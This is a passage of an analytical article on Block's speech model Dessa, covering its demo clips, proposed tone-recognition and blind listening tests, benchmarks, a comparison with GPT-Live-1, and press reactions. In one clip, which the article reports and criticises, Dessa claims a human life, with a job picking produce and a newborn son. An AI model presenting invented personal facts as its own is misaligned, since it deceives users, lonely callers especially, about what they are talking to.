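In "An anniversary surprise", Dessa gasps "oh my god" under its breath and then gives thanks in a voice that sounds close to tears. Block's caption leaves out what the surprise was and whether the person had asked Dessa to play a spouse. The performance is impressive because the voice moves quickly from shock to gratitude and the gasp is quiet, as people's gasps often are when they talk to themselves.

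It is hard to tell from the clip whether Dessa heard any emotion. A person with an anniversary surprise normally announces it in words, such as "Happy anniversary, I've booked the hotel where we met", and anyone reading those words would know to respond with shock and thanks. Dessa may also have picked up excitement in the speaker's voice, but the recording could sound the same if it had not.

IT之家 described a demonstration, possibly the same one, in which Dessa talks about how reassured the other person makes it feel and nearly chokes up. Dessa's tone matches its words, which is an achievement because a flat voice would have spoiled the line. However, this concerns only Dessa's own output.

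In "Life advice", Dessa responds to a person in a sympathetic voice. Block's caption, "Here it sounds genuinely empathetic", describes only the sound, not the problem or the advice. People who want advice usually explain what is wrong, so the person's words probably conveyed the emotion here too. Dessa might even use a gentle voice whenever someone asks for advice, because people in its training recordings often did.

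The advice also needs judging separately from the voice. Suppose someone says cheerfully, "I've stopped taking my heart tablets and I feel great." A model that matched the speaker's mood would sound delighted, when it should sound concerned and ask whether a doctor knew. Laidlaw thought Dessa was impressive until it had to work out what to say, and that weakness would do the most harm when people ask it for advice.

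"Expressive conversation" is the simplest of the three. In the caption, Block promises a "huge range in intonation and speed", which is a claim only about speech production. Range also doesn't show control, since a model that changed its pitch and pace at random would have a huge range and be exhausting to talk to. It matters more whether Dessa speeds up and slows down where a person would, and a listener can judge that only by following what both speakers are talking about.

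In one of the clips on X, a voice that Caffier heard as an African American man's says, when asked how he is doing, that he is tired from work. IT之家 noted that the voice also sounds tired. The question was a routine greeting, so there was little emotion for Dessa to recognise.

| Clip | Producing an emotional tone | Recognising the speaker's tone | Responding suitably |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anniversary surprise | Shock, then tearful thanks | Untested if the words announced the surprise | Good, if Dessa was playing a spouse |
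| Life advice | Sympathy | Untested if the person described the problem | The tone fits, but the advice matters more |
| Expressive conversation | A wide range | Little or no evidence | Depends on whether the changes fit the conversation |
| The tired worker | Fatigue | Little or no evidence | Natural from a person, untrue from a machine |

### How to test whether a model hears tone

Unlike an ordinary cascade, Dessa receives the speaker's tone, but it may make little use of it. *PersonaPlex* explains that when NVIDIA trained its full-duplex model, it gave errors in the sound codes that carry less of the meaning a fiftieth of the normal weight. This weighting applies to what the model learns to say, but training that puts little weight on predicting tone probably also does less to teach a model to use the tone it hears. Block has not disclosed how it weighted errors in Dessa's training.

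A tester could find this out by keeping the words the same and changing the tone. They could record an actor saying "I got the results back this morning" in a relieved voice, a frightened voice and a flat one. Twenty such sentences would make 60 recordings. The tester would play each recording to Dessa in a new conversation, then give only Dessa's replies to judges, who would guess which of the three tones Dessa had heard.

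If Dessa ignored tone, the judges would be correct about 20 times in 60. They would get 27 or more right by luck only about 4% of the time, so a score of 40 would be convincing evidence that tone affects the replies. The tester should also ask people to reply to the same recordings, because the tone in some of the actor's performances may be hard for anyone to recognize.

Dessa might get a high score simply by copying the voice it hears. Answering a frightened person in a frightened voice would make the judges' task easy, but it would make the caller feel worse. To check for this, the tester could give a second group of judges only a transcript of the replies. If they can still tell which tone Dessa heard, the tone changed Dessa's words as well as its voice. Other judges could then rate whether each reply would have helped.

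In a harder version, words and tone conflict, as when someone sobs "I'm fine" or laughs while saying "what a disaster". A single reply is then more informative, because a model that follows the words answers differently from one that follows the voice. Block's safety argument, that a voice assistant might carry on while someone is in serious pain, depends on cases like these. A transcript is enough if the person says "my chest hurts", so the ability to hear pain matters most when they say "no, go on" through gritted teeth.

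Ordinary tests of emotion recognition can hide the problem. If words and tone agree in 80% of a test's recordings, a model that ignores tone could score 80% from the words alone, while getting almost all of the other 20% wrong. Its developers might then conclude that it recognizes tone well.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found something similar in six models that take in sound and answer questions about it. The researchers separated emotion in the words from emotion in the voice, and included recordings in which the two conflicted. The models relied mainly on the words. When the words were neutral, the models tended to call the speaker neutral, whatever the voice was like. They did little better than guessing when the recordings contained only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

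These results are more than a year old, and newer models may well do better. It is also unclear how far they apply to Dessa. Models of this kind usually start from a text model, so they are already good with words before they are trained on audio, and they naturally keep relying on words afterwards. If Dessa was never trained on text, it may have had to rely on tone from the beginning, so I would guess that it does better on this test than its weak grasp of facts suggests. It might struggle with the conflict cases, where it would have to understand the words well enough to notice that the voice contradicts them.

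Block came close to proposing such a test with its sentence about the stolen CUDA code. A recording of Dessa giving a different, fitting answer to each way of stressing that sentence would have taken about two minutes to make and would have been better evidence of hearing than tearful thanks.

### The tired worker and his newborn son

Asked how he is doing, the tired worker replies, "man, I'm doing good, breh. I ain't gonna even lie. I'm tired." According to Caffier, the worker says he has to go to work and pick produce, then talks about a new baby boy whom he and his wife are calling Darius Johnson. Caffier found it odd that he doesn't mention the baby as a reason for being tired.

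No such man exists. Dessa most likely talks like one because people in its training recordings talked like that. A model trained to continue conversations learns what usually follows "how are you doing?", and people usually say they are good, tired or busy at work. If Block used only human conversation, the recordings contain almost no examples of a speaker truthfully saying that they are a computer program with no job.

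Each answer then makes others more likely. Once the voice has mentioned work, naming a kind of work is a natural continuation, and a man talking about his life may well go on to his family. The model can do this without a plan for a character, as long as it keeps producing sounds that fit what came before. This would also explain why the baby and the fatigue are only loosely connected, since each remark is plausible after the last one but they don't come from a consistent story. The evidence for this is slight, because real fathers also blame their jobs for their tiredness.

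Text models have the same tendency. Before developers train them to act as assistants, they will readily continue a conversation as a nurse or a teenager. That training includes many examples of an assistant that describes itself as an AI. Block has not said whether Dessa had any comparable training. If Dessa did, it failed to prevent this conversation, unless someone had asked Dessa to play a part before the clip began.

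Block says Dessa picks "its own voice and personality", but the process is probably less deliberate than "picks" suggests. At the start of a conversation, a model like Dessa has produced no speech, so many voices are possible. Its first sounds are partly random, and they already suggest a sex, an age and an accent. After that, the most likely continuation is more of the same voice. By comparison, *one model talks another one thinks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-Live has nine predefined voices and safeguards against imitating real people.

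The choice of voice can affect the choice of life story. If people with a certain accent talked about manual work more often in the recordings, Dessa would tend to give that accent manual jobs. It might even exaggerate the pattern. Developers often make a model's choices less random by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. Suppose that, for one accent, the recordings mention manual work 60% of the time and office work 40%. Squaring the probabilities gives

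0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69,

so manual work would come up 69% of the time. Block has not described how Dessa makes its choices or who the people in its recordings were, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened. One conversation can't settle it, since plenty of people of every background pick produce and have babies.

### Objections to the clip

Caffier wrote that readers could "likely guess the sort of replies this post got", but quoted none. The press appears not to have reported what the replies said. Croucher, who embedded the same post in an article, mainly objected to Dessa because a convincing voice helps criminals, and that objection would apply equally to a voice of any background. So some people probably objected to the clip or mocked it, but there is no documented account of their reasons.

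Stereotyping would be an obvious reason. A technology company published a synthetic Black man who speaks in dialect and picks produce for a living, and in the United States the image of a Black man picking crops recalls slavery and sharecropping. "Pick produce" might also mean filling grocery orders in a shop or warehouse, which would weaken but not remove the association. Another possible objection is that Block used Black speakers' voices to advertise a product. Judging that objection would require knowing whose conversations Block recorded, on what terms, and whether the speakers agreed to this use.

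Block could reply that it did not write the character. If Dessa really does choose its own voice and words, this is true, but Block still chose this clip to represent the model in public, presumably over other conversations in other voices. It could easily put the clip in context by publishing Dessa's answers to "how are you doing?" from 100 consecutive conversations. If the characters included Black accountants and white fruit pickers, the charge of stereotyping would be much weaker.

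Removing Black voices altogether would be a poor solution. A model that had learned from a wide range of Americans but spoke only like some of them would have a different and arguably worse bias. The voices that listeners notice as Black may also be a narrow selection. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes a synthetic voice that a focus group of African American IT workers considered representative. The group suggested that other listeners had trouble recognising it because they did not associate an educated, professional voice without dialect with African Americans, possibly out of prejudice. If that is right, Dessa could speak in many Black voices and the public would notice mainly the ones in dialect. A company choosing clips to show off its model's range would be drawn to the same ones.

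A similar argument arose in November over another company's product. *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) reported a backlash against a lifelike avatar with the appearance and mannerisms of a Black woman. "Digital blackface" usually means non-Black people using Black images or voices as a costume online. The charge fits an avatar more easily than a voice that Block says it did not choose, because an avatar's makers decide how it looks.

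The invented life also raises a problem unrelated to race. A listener who knows the clip is a demonstration can enjoy the story of Darius, but a lonely person who talks to the same voice every evening might take it seriously enough to buy the baby a present. Even someone who knows the voice is artificial may find that hard to remember when the voice mentions a wife and a hard day at work, and would have no way to tell which of its other statements were also made up.

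### Giving a voice model a fixed role

PersonaPlex is NVIDIA's attempt to let developers choose a full-duplex model's voice and role. NVIDIA says Moshi, the earlier model it is based on, locked users into one voice and one role. Developers supply a short voice sample and a written description of the role, such as an agent called Brody Murphy at a health insurer, with the prices of the available plans.

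The method uses the same tendency that probably produced the tired worker. Before the conversation starts, the system puts the voice sample into the model's own sound stream, as if the model had just been speaking, and puts the description into its text stream. The model receives a steady tone in place of a caller's voice. When the real caller arrives, the most likely continuation is to keep speaking in that voice and acting as Brody Murphy. The developer has, in effect, made the early choices that Dessa makes by chance.

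It works well. NVIDIA measured how closely each model's voice matched the sample, with 1 being a perfect match. PersonaPlex scored 0.57, and its public version scored 0.65. Moshi, which keeps its own voice, scored 0.10. To test the roles, NVIDIA wrote seven questions for each of 50 customer service jobs. An AI grader gave PersonaPlex's answers an average of 4.48 out of 5, compared with 1.75 for Moshi and 4.73 for Google's Gemini.

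The type of question closest to the tired worker's situation is about something missing from the role description. For example, a caller asks Brody Murphy about the rules for a kind of insurance not covered in his instructions. The agent should admit to not knowing rather than make something up. Even with a clear role, PersonaPlex scored lower on these questions than on any of the other six types, though its average of 4.3 was still good.

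Teaching roles also took fairly little data and computing time. NVIDIA started from Moshi and trained it on about 2,250 hours of synthetic conversations, which took six hours on eight processors. A quarter of the data was enough to raise the score for keeping to a role from 1.75 to 4.20. Block would not need to rebuild Dessa to do something similar, but NVIDIA's conversations came from text models, and if Dessa were trained on them, it could no longer be described as having learned only from human speech.

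NVIDIA's use of real telephone calls shows how a developer can control a model's invented biography. For the public version, a language model wrote a role description for each of 7,303 calls. A detailed one might describe a teacher who has lived in California for 21 years and dislikes meetings. When the speaker mentions teaching, the model learns that such facts come from the description. Other descriptions contained little more than "You enjoy having a good conversation." A speaker in one of those calls might still mention a job or a child, so the model would also learn to invent personal details when the description is short. I expect PersonaPlex would invent a family too if a developer gave it only that sentence and a caller asked about its weekend.

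A voice with a fixed role can also mislead callers. Brody Murphy is as fictional as Darius Johnson's father, and a caller could take him for a real employee. But a developer chose the Murphy role, can read its description, and can add a sentence requiring him to say he is an AI.

Dessa has no text stream in which to put such a sentence, but Block could begin each conversation with a few seconds of recorded speech in Dessa's own stream, in a chosen voice, such as "Hi, I'm Dessa. I'm an AI, so I don't have a job or a family." This would set the voice fairly reliably, since the model would have a sample to continue. The role would be harder to maintain, because Dessa's recordings presumably contain thousands of tired workers and almost no speakers who are AIs. Ten minutes into a friendly conversation, a question about its day could easily lead Dessa to claim the job and the baby again.

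## The recording with ChatGPT's voice, and what a fair comparison needs

In the last clip on Block's page, Dessa talks with GPT-Live-1, the model behind ChatGPT's voice. No person speaks in this clip, although Block introduces the clips as recordings of a person talking to Dessa. According to a notice below the clip, the developer of GPT-Live-1 (OpenAI) "has not reviewed or endorsed Dessa".

Caffier wrote in Gizmodo that ChatGPT "sounds downright robotic" next to Dessa. He seems to be describing a side-by-side video on X, which may be the same recording. Many listeners might agree with him, but Block made both sides of the comparison.

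### How GPT-Live-1 works

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presents it as the successor to two earlier designs, a cascade and the turn-based Advanced Voice Mode.

Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that earlier versions of the system needed a small separate program, called a turn detector, to guess when the user had finished speaking. GPT-Live has no turn detector between the user and the voice model, so sound streams straight into the model and speech streams out.

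The reasoning model that handles harder questions, GPT-5.5 at launch, runs separately. To save time, the server sends it the conversation's background as soon as the call begins. Since September, developers building on GPT-Live-1 have been able to choose a different reasoning model, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Block's claim that voice AI turns speech into text

Block writes that current voice AI "turns your voice into text". This is true of cascades, which several companies still sell, but not of GPT-Live-1's voice model, which receives the sound itself. It was already untrue of Advanced Voice Mode. Elsewhere on the page, Block refers to "most voice AI", which is easier to defend.

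GPT-Live does produce transcripts. According to Uberti and Malkani, a server prepares them during the call for display in the ChatGPT app, for analytics and for some safety systems. The voice model does not wait for the transcript, although a user who sees the words appear on the screen could easily conclude that the model is reading them.

Block's criticism better fits the reasoning model, which OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) calls a "backend text model". If a caller sighs, mentions that a brother is back in hospital and asks about visiting hours, the voice model receives the sigh, but the model that looks up the hours probably receives only words. This does little harm if the voice model gives the answer gently. It would matter more if the reasoning model had to judge whether the caller sounded too breathless to wait for a doctor.

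TML-Interaction-Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, also takes in sound directly. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*, the model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound and video, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. It too hands long tasks to a second model in the background. It has 276 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at any time. Other companies had therefore removed the transcript from the live conversation before Block presented Dessa.

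### Why the clip is not a controlled comparison

Block chose the clip and does not say how many conversations between the two models it recorded or what settings it used. The settings could make a large difference. ChatGPT users can pick the voice and one of three levels of reasoning, and developers who use GPT-Live-1 in their own products can also give it written instructions about tone, pace and style. Listeners therefore can't tell whether Block asked GPT-Live-1 to chat like a friend, or gave it no instructions and so recorded it talking like a helpful assistant.

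The connection also matters, because Dessa can run on the laptop that makes the recording, while GPT-Live-1's voice has to cross the internet. Uberti and Malkani write that when data arrives late, the software stretches the sound slightly to cover the gap, then speeds it up to catch up. On a bad connection, this could make any voice sound less human.

Some of the robotic impression may come from delay. In Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026), engineers played recorded sentences to an iPhone through an artificial mouth, 30 times for each condition. GPT-Live-1 typically took about 1.1 seconds to make its first sound, whereas people take about 0.2 seconds to reply to one another. When the engineers interrupted it, it took about 1.4 seconds to fall silent, half a second longer than Advanced Voice Mode. Dessa tends to interrupt, so it would make these delays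 more noticeable than a polite human caller would.

The slowness helps when a sound isn't an interruption. Agora also played 60 coughs and snatches of background speech that should not have stopped a model. GPT-Live-1 stopped for one of them and Advanced Voice Mode for 22. Agora sells networking for voice products, and acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stress problems with connections. Its engineers also thought that GPT-Live-1's emotional tone changed naturally with the conversation, though they did not measure this. They were comparing it with older versions of ChatGPT, while Caffier was comparing it with Dessa, so the same voice could sound natural to them and robotic to Caffier.

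The two products also have different aims. OpenAI's examples of uses for ChatGPT's voice include hands-free help, language practice and bedtime stories, while Block wants talking with Dessa to feel like talking with a person. Complaining about a tiring shift makes Dessa more lifelike but would be a fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI also monitors whether users become emotionally reliant on GPT-Live, which may give it a reason to keep the model from expressing tearful gratitude, even if the model could.

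### How the benchmarks work

Researchers have standard tests for some of the abilities that Block advertises. The best known is Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded speech to a model and records what the model does. The first version covers four situations:

- **Pauses**: the speaker stops in the middle of a thought, and the model should stay silent.
- **Backchannels**: the speaker talks at length, and the model should murmur now and then without taking over. The test compares the timing of its murmurs with that of human listeners.
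- **Ends of turns**: the speaker finishes, and the model should answer promptly.
- **Interruptions**: the speaker cuts in with something new, and the model should respond to it. An AI grader scores the quality of the answer.

The main measure is the takeover rate, the share of trials in which the model starts its own turn. The rate should be low at pauses and high at ends of turns, so a model cannot do well on both by always talking or always keeping quiet. *An LLM Is All You Need* describes one run as having 353 pauses, 55 backchannel recordings, 119 ends of turns and 200 interruptions. With only 55 backchannel recordings, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

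*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tests how a model responds to four events while it is speaking: the user interrupts, the user murmurs "mm-hm", someone else speaks to the user, or voices start in the background. The test records whether the model answers or carries on, how quickly it stops, and how quickly it begins a new reply.

Two results in *D2* (2026) show why a single score can mislead. Qwen3-Omni-D2, a full-duplex model adapted from a turn-based one, answered 99.2% of finished turns, taking 0.52 seconds on average. But it stayed silent through only 21.3% of the synthetic pauses and talked over the rest. BayLing-Duplex waited through 72.2% of the pauses but took 5.57 seconds to answer a finished turn. A short clip could hide the first model's interruptions if the speaker never paused, or the second model's delays if an editor trimmed the silences.

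### Scores for systems that people have tested

The broadest comparison is the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The figures below come from the leaderboard as it stood in late November 2026, when it did not include Dessa.

| System | Conversation handling | Spoken reasoning | Time to first sound | Preference rating |
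|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 98.9% | 99.7% | 8.83 s | – |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low effort | 97.3% | 89.0% | 1.24 s | 1022 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 0.81 s | 1053 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 91.7% | 1.18 s | 1083 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium effort | 94.9% | 90.1% | 1.34 s | 1013 |
| PersonaPlex | 91.0% | 19.1% | – | – |
| Moshi | 61.0% | 4.4% | – | – |

Sol and Astra are the reasoning models behind GPT-Live-1. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains how the tests work. The conversation handling test combines parts of both versions of Full-Duplex-Bench. The spoken reasoning score is the share of 1,000 recorded logic and counting questions that the model answers correctly, and the time to first sound is its average delay on those questions. For the preference rating, people talk to two systems about the same task, such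 as booking a dental check-up, without knowing which systems they are, and choose one.

StepAudio 3 Realtime, from the Chinese company StepFun, has the best score for conversation handling but takes almost nine seconds to begin answering a reasoning question, a delay that evidently doesn't lower its conversation score. NVIDIA's PersonaPlex handles conversation nearly as well as the leaders but gets fewer than one in five reasoning questions right. Dessa might also be better at conversation than at reasoning, since its timing in the clips is much better than its grasp of a guessing game.

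The preference ratings use the Elo scale, on which Gemini 3.8 Live's 70-point lead over GPT-Live-1 with Astra means that people would choose it about 60% of the time. ChatGPT's voice is the most famous one Block could have picked for its clip, but it isn't the one people like best in these tests. However, the tests use practical tasks, such as making a dental appointment, in which people may not care whether the voice can laugh.

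Scores from different testers are hard to combine. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 beat its older model, GPT-Realtime-2.1, by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. On Artificial Analysis's version, the two are within five points, and the older model is slightly ahead at some settings. Testers also report different delays for the same model. Thinking Machines reported 0.57 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 0.40 seconds for its own model, while Artificial Analysis measured 0.96 seconds for the Gemini model at its minimal setting.

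Tests with the same name can measure different abilities. *TurnBench* (2026) criticises full-duplex benchmarks for each defining backchannels and interruptions in its own way. The backchannel test in the first Full-Duplex-Bench measures whether the model makes sounds like "mm-hm" while a person talks. Artificial Analysis uses the later version, which measures whether the model keeps talking when a person makes those sounds. A model that never said "mm-hm" could get full marks on the later test, so the leaderboard does not test one of the abilities Block is proudest of.

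As of early December, nobody appears to have published a benchmark score, a listening test or an independent trial of Dessa. Block could produce a score without releasing the model, because Full-Duplex-Bench needs only a way to play sound in and record what comes out. The score would show whether Dessa interrupts people who pause to think, but not whether its voice sounds human, because none of the benchmark's tests measures whether a laugh sounds real.

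### A blind listening test

Only listeners can judge that, and they should not know which system they are hearing. As *one model talks another one thinks* reports, raters in OpenAI's own preference test preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time after five- to ten-minute conversations, but OpenAI published no comparison with a rival's voice.

A fair test of Dessa against GPT-Live-1 could use 20 callers and ten everyday situations, such as planning a birthday, telling a funny story or describing a bad day at work. Each caller would discuss every situation with both systems, in random order, for five minutes each. This would produce 200 pairs of conversations and take about 33 hours. The testers would keep every recording, including the bad ones, and a computer would choose a random 30 seconds from each. Loudness and sound quality would have to match, because people often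 prefer the louder of two recordings.

Each pair would go to a different listener, who would answer "Which of these sounds more like a person in a natural conversation?" A separate question should ask which one the listener would rather talk to, since some people may find a machine that sounds very human unpleasant. If listeners truly preferred one system 60% of the time, 200 independent judgements would give about an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Detecting a 55% preference with the same chance would take nearly 800. Judgements about the same caller are not fully independent, so adding callers would help more than adding situations.

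The hardest part would be hiding from listeners which system is which, because millions of people know ChatGPT's voices and GPT-Live-1 may mention that it is an AI. The testers could choose one of ChatGPT's less familiar voices, drop any excerpt in which either system describes itself as a machine, and ask listeners afterwards whether they recognised a voice. If Dessa won only among those who had recognised ChatGPT, the result would reflect reputation more than sound.

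To help explain the result, the testers could repeat the comparison with GPT-Live-1 instructed to chat casually, which would show how much of the difference comes from its assistant-like manner. They could also shorten the gaps before replies so that both systems answered equally fast, which would separate the effect of the voice from that of the delay. Adding recordings of two people talking would show how far each system is from a human. If listeners could not tell Dessa from a person, they would pick the person about half the time.

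A second group of listeners should hear the full five minutes. Dessa would probably do best in the short excerpts, where a well-timed gasp matters a lot and Dessa has little time to lose track of the subject. Suppose it won 130 of 200 short comparisons, or 65%, with a margin of error of about seven points. If it won only 90 of 200 full conversations, or 45%, Caffier would have been right about the voice, but people who wanted a sensible conversation might still prefer ChatGPT.

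## How users and the press reacted

The people who judged Dessa in October and November did so without a blind test. They knew they were hearing a machine, and most knew that Dorsey was promoting it. Nearly every reviewer admired the voice, but the complaints varied, which helps explain why the overall reaction seemed mixed.

### The first hours on X

The identification number of a post on X encodes the time of posting, which establishes the order of events on 23 October. Thurairatnam posted the clip of the tired worker, with his invented job and baby, at about 12:38 pm Toronto time. Dorsey told his millions of followers about Dessa at about 2:24 pm, and the guessing game followed at about 2:52 pm. The clip was therefore probably some people's first impression of the model, which may have added to the replies that Caffier hinted at.

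The news site Digg counted 3.3 million combined views and 26,100 likes about five hours after it first detected the story. That is a lot of attention for an unreleased speech model, but fewer people than that must have listened to a clip. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if they never play the video, and one person can account for several views.

Likes are closer to a measure of approval. There was one for about every 126 views, but X doesn't show a count of dislikes. If 100,000 people see a post, it would show 800 likes whether the other 99,200 people don't care about it or 10,000 of them are disgusted by it. The post that disgusts people might well spread further because angry people reply to it and share it.

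Dorsey's fame also inflates the totals, since almost anything he announces reaches a large audience. Comparing them with the totals for his other announcements would give a better idea of how much interest Dessa itself created.

### Praise from Block and from outsiders

Some of the strongest praise came from the people who made or paid for the model. Dorsey called Dessa the most authentic model of its kind, a description that appears word for word on Block's page, so it is better read as advertising than as a listener's impression.

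Thurairatnam called Dessa a "GPT3 moment for speech". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, became famous largely for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the conversation. Given several English words with their French translations, it could translate the next word without further training. One model could therefore do many jobs that nobody had specifically trained it to do.

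One of Block's open questions about models like Dessa is what kinds of in-context learning they can perform. It seems premature to announce a GPT-3 moment while that question is open. A simple test would take a minute. Someone could say "cat" aloud and then whisper it, do the same with "table" and "river", then say "horse" aloud and wait. If Dessa whispered "horse", it would have picked up the pattern from three examples.

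Thurairatnam may have meant something looser, perhaps that training on speech alone has started to work and that larger models will be much better. That could be right, but Block has published only recordings, so outsiders have to guess how Dessa compares with a smaller version. By contrast, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave results for eight model sizes, so readers could see how performance improved with size, and within weeks OpenAI let invited outsiders try the largest model.

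Enthusiastic posts from the Dessa team are fairly easy to identify because Block's page lists the whole team, including three current interns and two former ones. Posts from Block's other employees and its shareholders, who also have reasons to praise the model, are harder to identify. Outsiders did praise the model. The News International reported that some people "really loved this technology", but it named no speech researcher among them, and the coverage does not seem to have prominently featured an endorsement from any outside specialist.

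### The press verdicts

The first articles appeared within a day. The technology site The Verge, which had published its report by the morning of 24 October, found some of the chats "a little awkward and uncanny". These are different faults. Conversations between people can also be awkward, when someone answers too late, interrupts at a bad moment or misses the point. A voice is uncanny when it is so nearly human that the remaining differences are disturbing.

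The awkwardness may not be entirely Dessa's fault. In a demonstration, a person has to chat naturally while showing off a product, and two people recorded that way might sound stilted too. If Block had also recorded the intern playing the guessing game with a colleague, listeners could have made a fair comparison.

The News International published its first article less than 14 hours after Dorsey's post. According to the headline, users "aren't happy", but the article described a much milder "mixed response". That phrase is also vague, because it could apply whether half the replies were hostile or one in ten. Sorting a random sample of 400 replies to Dorsey's post into favourable, hostile and neutral would have given each share to within about five percentage points, though only among people who reply to Dorsey, who are hardly typical of the public.

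The word "users" is misleading here too. Dessa had no public users, so the unhappy "users" must have been users of X who had heard or read about it. Laidlaw also wrote that "users" speak to the bot in the demos, though the person in the guessing game was a Block intern.

Caffier, writing in Gizmodo about two hours later, was warmer. He was most struck by how human the voice sounded, and he treated the extra guesses in the guessing game as a funny lapse. He used "uncannily" almost as a compliment, while The Verge used "uncanny" as a criticism. He predicted that people would have to get better at spotting machines once a voice this convincing was widely used.

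Caffier also suspected that Block wanted publicity, perhaps to make its name better known to people who still think of it as Square. This is plausible as one motive among several, but it doesn't explain the timing very well, since the company changed its name in 2021.

Caffier credited The Verge with his explanation of how Dessa works, and all the reviewers heard much the same selected recordings. Their agreement that Dessa sounds human is therefore good evidence of how it sounds in those recordings, but little evidence of how it sounds in ordinary conversations. The same limitation applies to TechCrunch's description of the voice as "eerily human", published the same day.

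SmartArena focused more on the evidence and concluded that Dessa was an interesting experiment but had not been shown to be the best or safest voice assistant. It also objected to the opening of Block's page, which compares Dessa to a child who learns to talk by listening. SmartArena thought the comparison helped explain Block's motives but proved nothing technical.

Rough numbers support that objection. A child who hears 12,000 words a day hears about 22 million in five years. The earlier estimates of Dessa's training data were 33 billion words, or 1.1 billion on much more cautious assumptions, so Dessa would have heard between 50 and 1,500 times as many words as a five-year-old. The child also sees what people are talking about and gets results from speaking, such as a biscuit after asking for one. Dessa may have learned from sound alone, but it probably needed to hear far more speech than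 a child does.

On 26 October, Croucher gave a more mixed opinion in Newsweek. He thought voices like Dessa's could make drama cheaper to produce, make automated helplines easier for elderly callers, and comfort lonely people in something like the way a pet does. But he considered their resemblance to a person's voice dangerous in itself, mainly because it would help fraudsters.

The Blaze published Laidlaw's review on 4 November, 12 days after the announcement. Laidlaw was impressed by Dessa's speech and called its pauses and inflections indistinguishable from a real person's, but he found the bot itself "kind of dumb". This was the harshest of the main verdicts on Dessa's intelligence, and he devoted half his headline to it. Caffier had observed a similar weakness but found the lapse amusing and gave it one sentence.

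Laidlaw's judgement needs qualifying, because small talk rarely sounds clever. A transcript of two friends chatting at a bus stop might contain little more than "no way", "I know, right?" and a complaint about the rain, but no one would conclude that they were stupid. A voice model that learned from such conversations will naturally produce similar ones, and a reviewer used to ChatGPT may mistake chattiness for stupidity. This defence doesn't cover mistakes such as guessing again after winning, which would be odd even in small talk.

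### What the objections were about

Most of the criticism falls under four headings:

| Objection | Raised by | Recording that prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation is awkward | The Verge | Some of the chats |
| The model understands too little | Caffier, Laidlaw | The guessing game, in Caffier's case |
| The voice is too much like a person's | Croucher | None in particular, though he embedded the tired worker |
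| Outsiders cannot test it | SmartArena | All of them |

These objections come from different camps of critics, and no single improvement by Block could satisfy them all. Smoother timing would please The Verge's reviewer but alarm Croucher, who already found the voice too convincing. Better comprehension would answer Laidlaw's objection but also make the model more useful to fraudsters, who need a voice that can follow what the victim is saying. Having the voice identify itself as an AI at the start of each call would partly address Croucher's concern, at least with honest operators, but none of the other three objections.

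Most of the named reviewers had mixed views themselves, rather than dividing into admirers and opponents. Caffier and Laidlaw both praised the voice and criticised the comprehension, and Croucher listed benefits before turning to the dangers. They disagreed mainly about how much each point mattered. A few extra guesses are acceptable in a voice for an audio drama, since a writer could supply the lines, but not in help with a tax return.

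Lack of access would be the easiest objection to remove, and doing so would help settle two of the others. The News International pointed out in its second article that every demo so far had come from Block.

Listening to a conversation is a poor guide to what taking part in it is like. A half-second overlap sounds lively to a listener, but the person speaking may feel interrupted and lose their train of thought. A reply that sounds dull to a listener may also be exactly what the speaker wanted. Wider access could therefore change opinions of Dessa in either direction. Croucher's would probably change least, since his objection becomes stronger the better Dessa works.

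### Mistakes in the coverage

The News International made the most consequential error by writing "thousands of times fewer words" where Block had written "hundreds". This overstates Block's claim about Dessa's efficiency roughly tenfold.

The estimate of 33 billion words for Dessa is several times the amount GPT-2 was trained on, but a tenth of that estimate, 3.3 billion, is only about half of GPT-2's amount. A reader who relied on the newspaper could therefore reasonably conclude that Dessa had learned to talk from less language than GPT-2, an early text model. Block's own wording does not establish this.

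The News International's other article said that ChatGPT and Gemini convert a person's voice into text before replying. This was out of date for ChatGPT, as was Block's similar generalisation about current voice AI. The article therefore credited Dessa with an advantage that ChatGPT, its best-known rival, already had.

Laidlaw introduced Dessa as part of a continuing attempt to create consciousness through artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Block states no such aim and does not claim that Dessa is conscious. Laidlaw also called the developer "a new AI giant", while Block describes the lab as "(very) small". A voice that keeps guessing after it has won would naturally disappoint readers who expected a giant company's attempt to build a conscious machine.

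## The objection that a human-sounding voice helps fraud

Croucher makes the fullest case that Dessa is dangerous. The robotic voice of older telephone systems was tedious, he argues, but it let people recognize a machine at once. Block built Dessa to remove that sign, for reasons Croucher accepts are benevolent, but fraudsters could use the same kind of voice. Because a machine can keep talking without taking up their time, they would no longer have to concentrate on the most gullible people.

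Croucher sees a harm in each benefit he grants. Cheaper drama and better helplines would take work from actors and customer service agents, and the warm voice that reassures an elderly caller would also make her less wary if a crook were using it.

His first step needs a qualification. Human callers have long committed telephone fraud, so a human voice never showed that a caller was honest. If robotic voices disappear, people lose a way to recognise automated calls. That is a real loss, but a smaller one than losing a way to recognise fraud.

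### Whether listeners can tell

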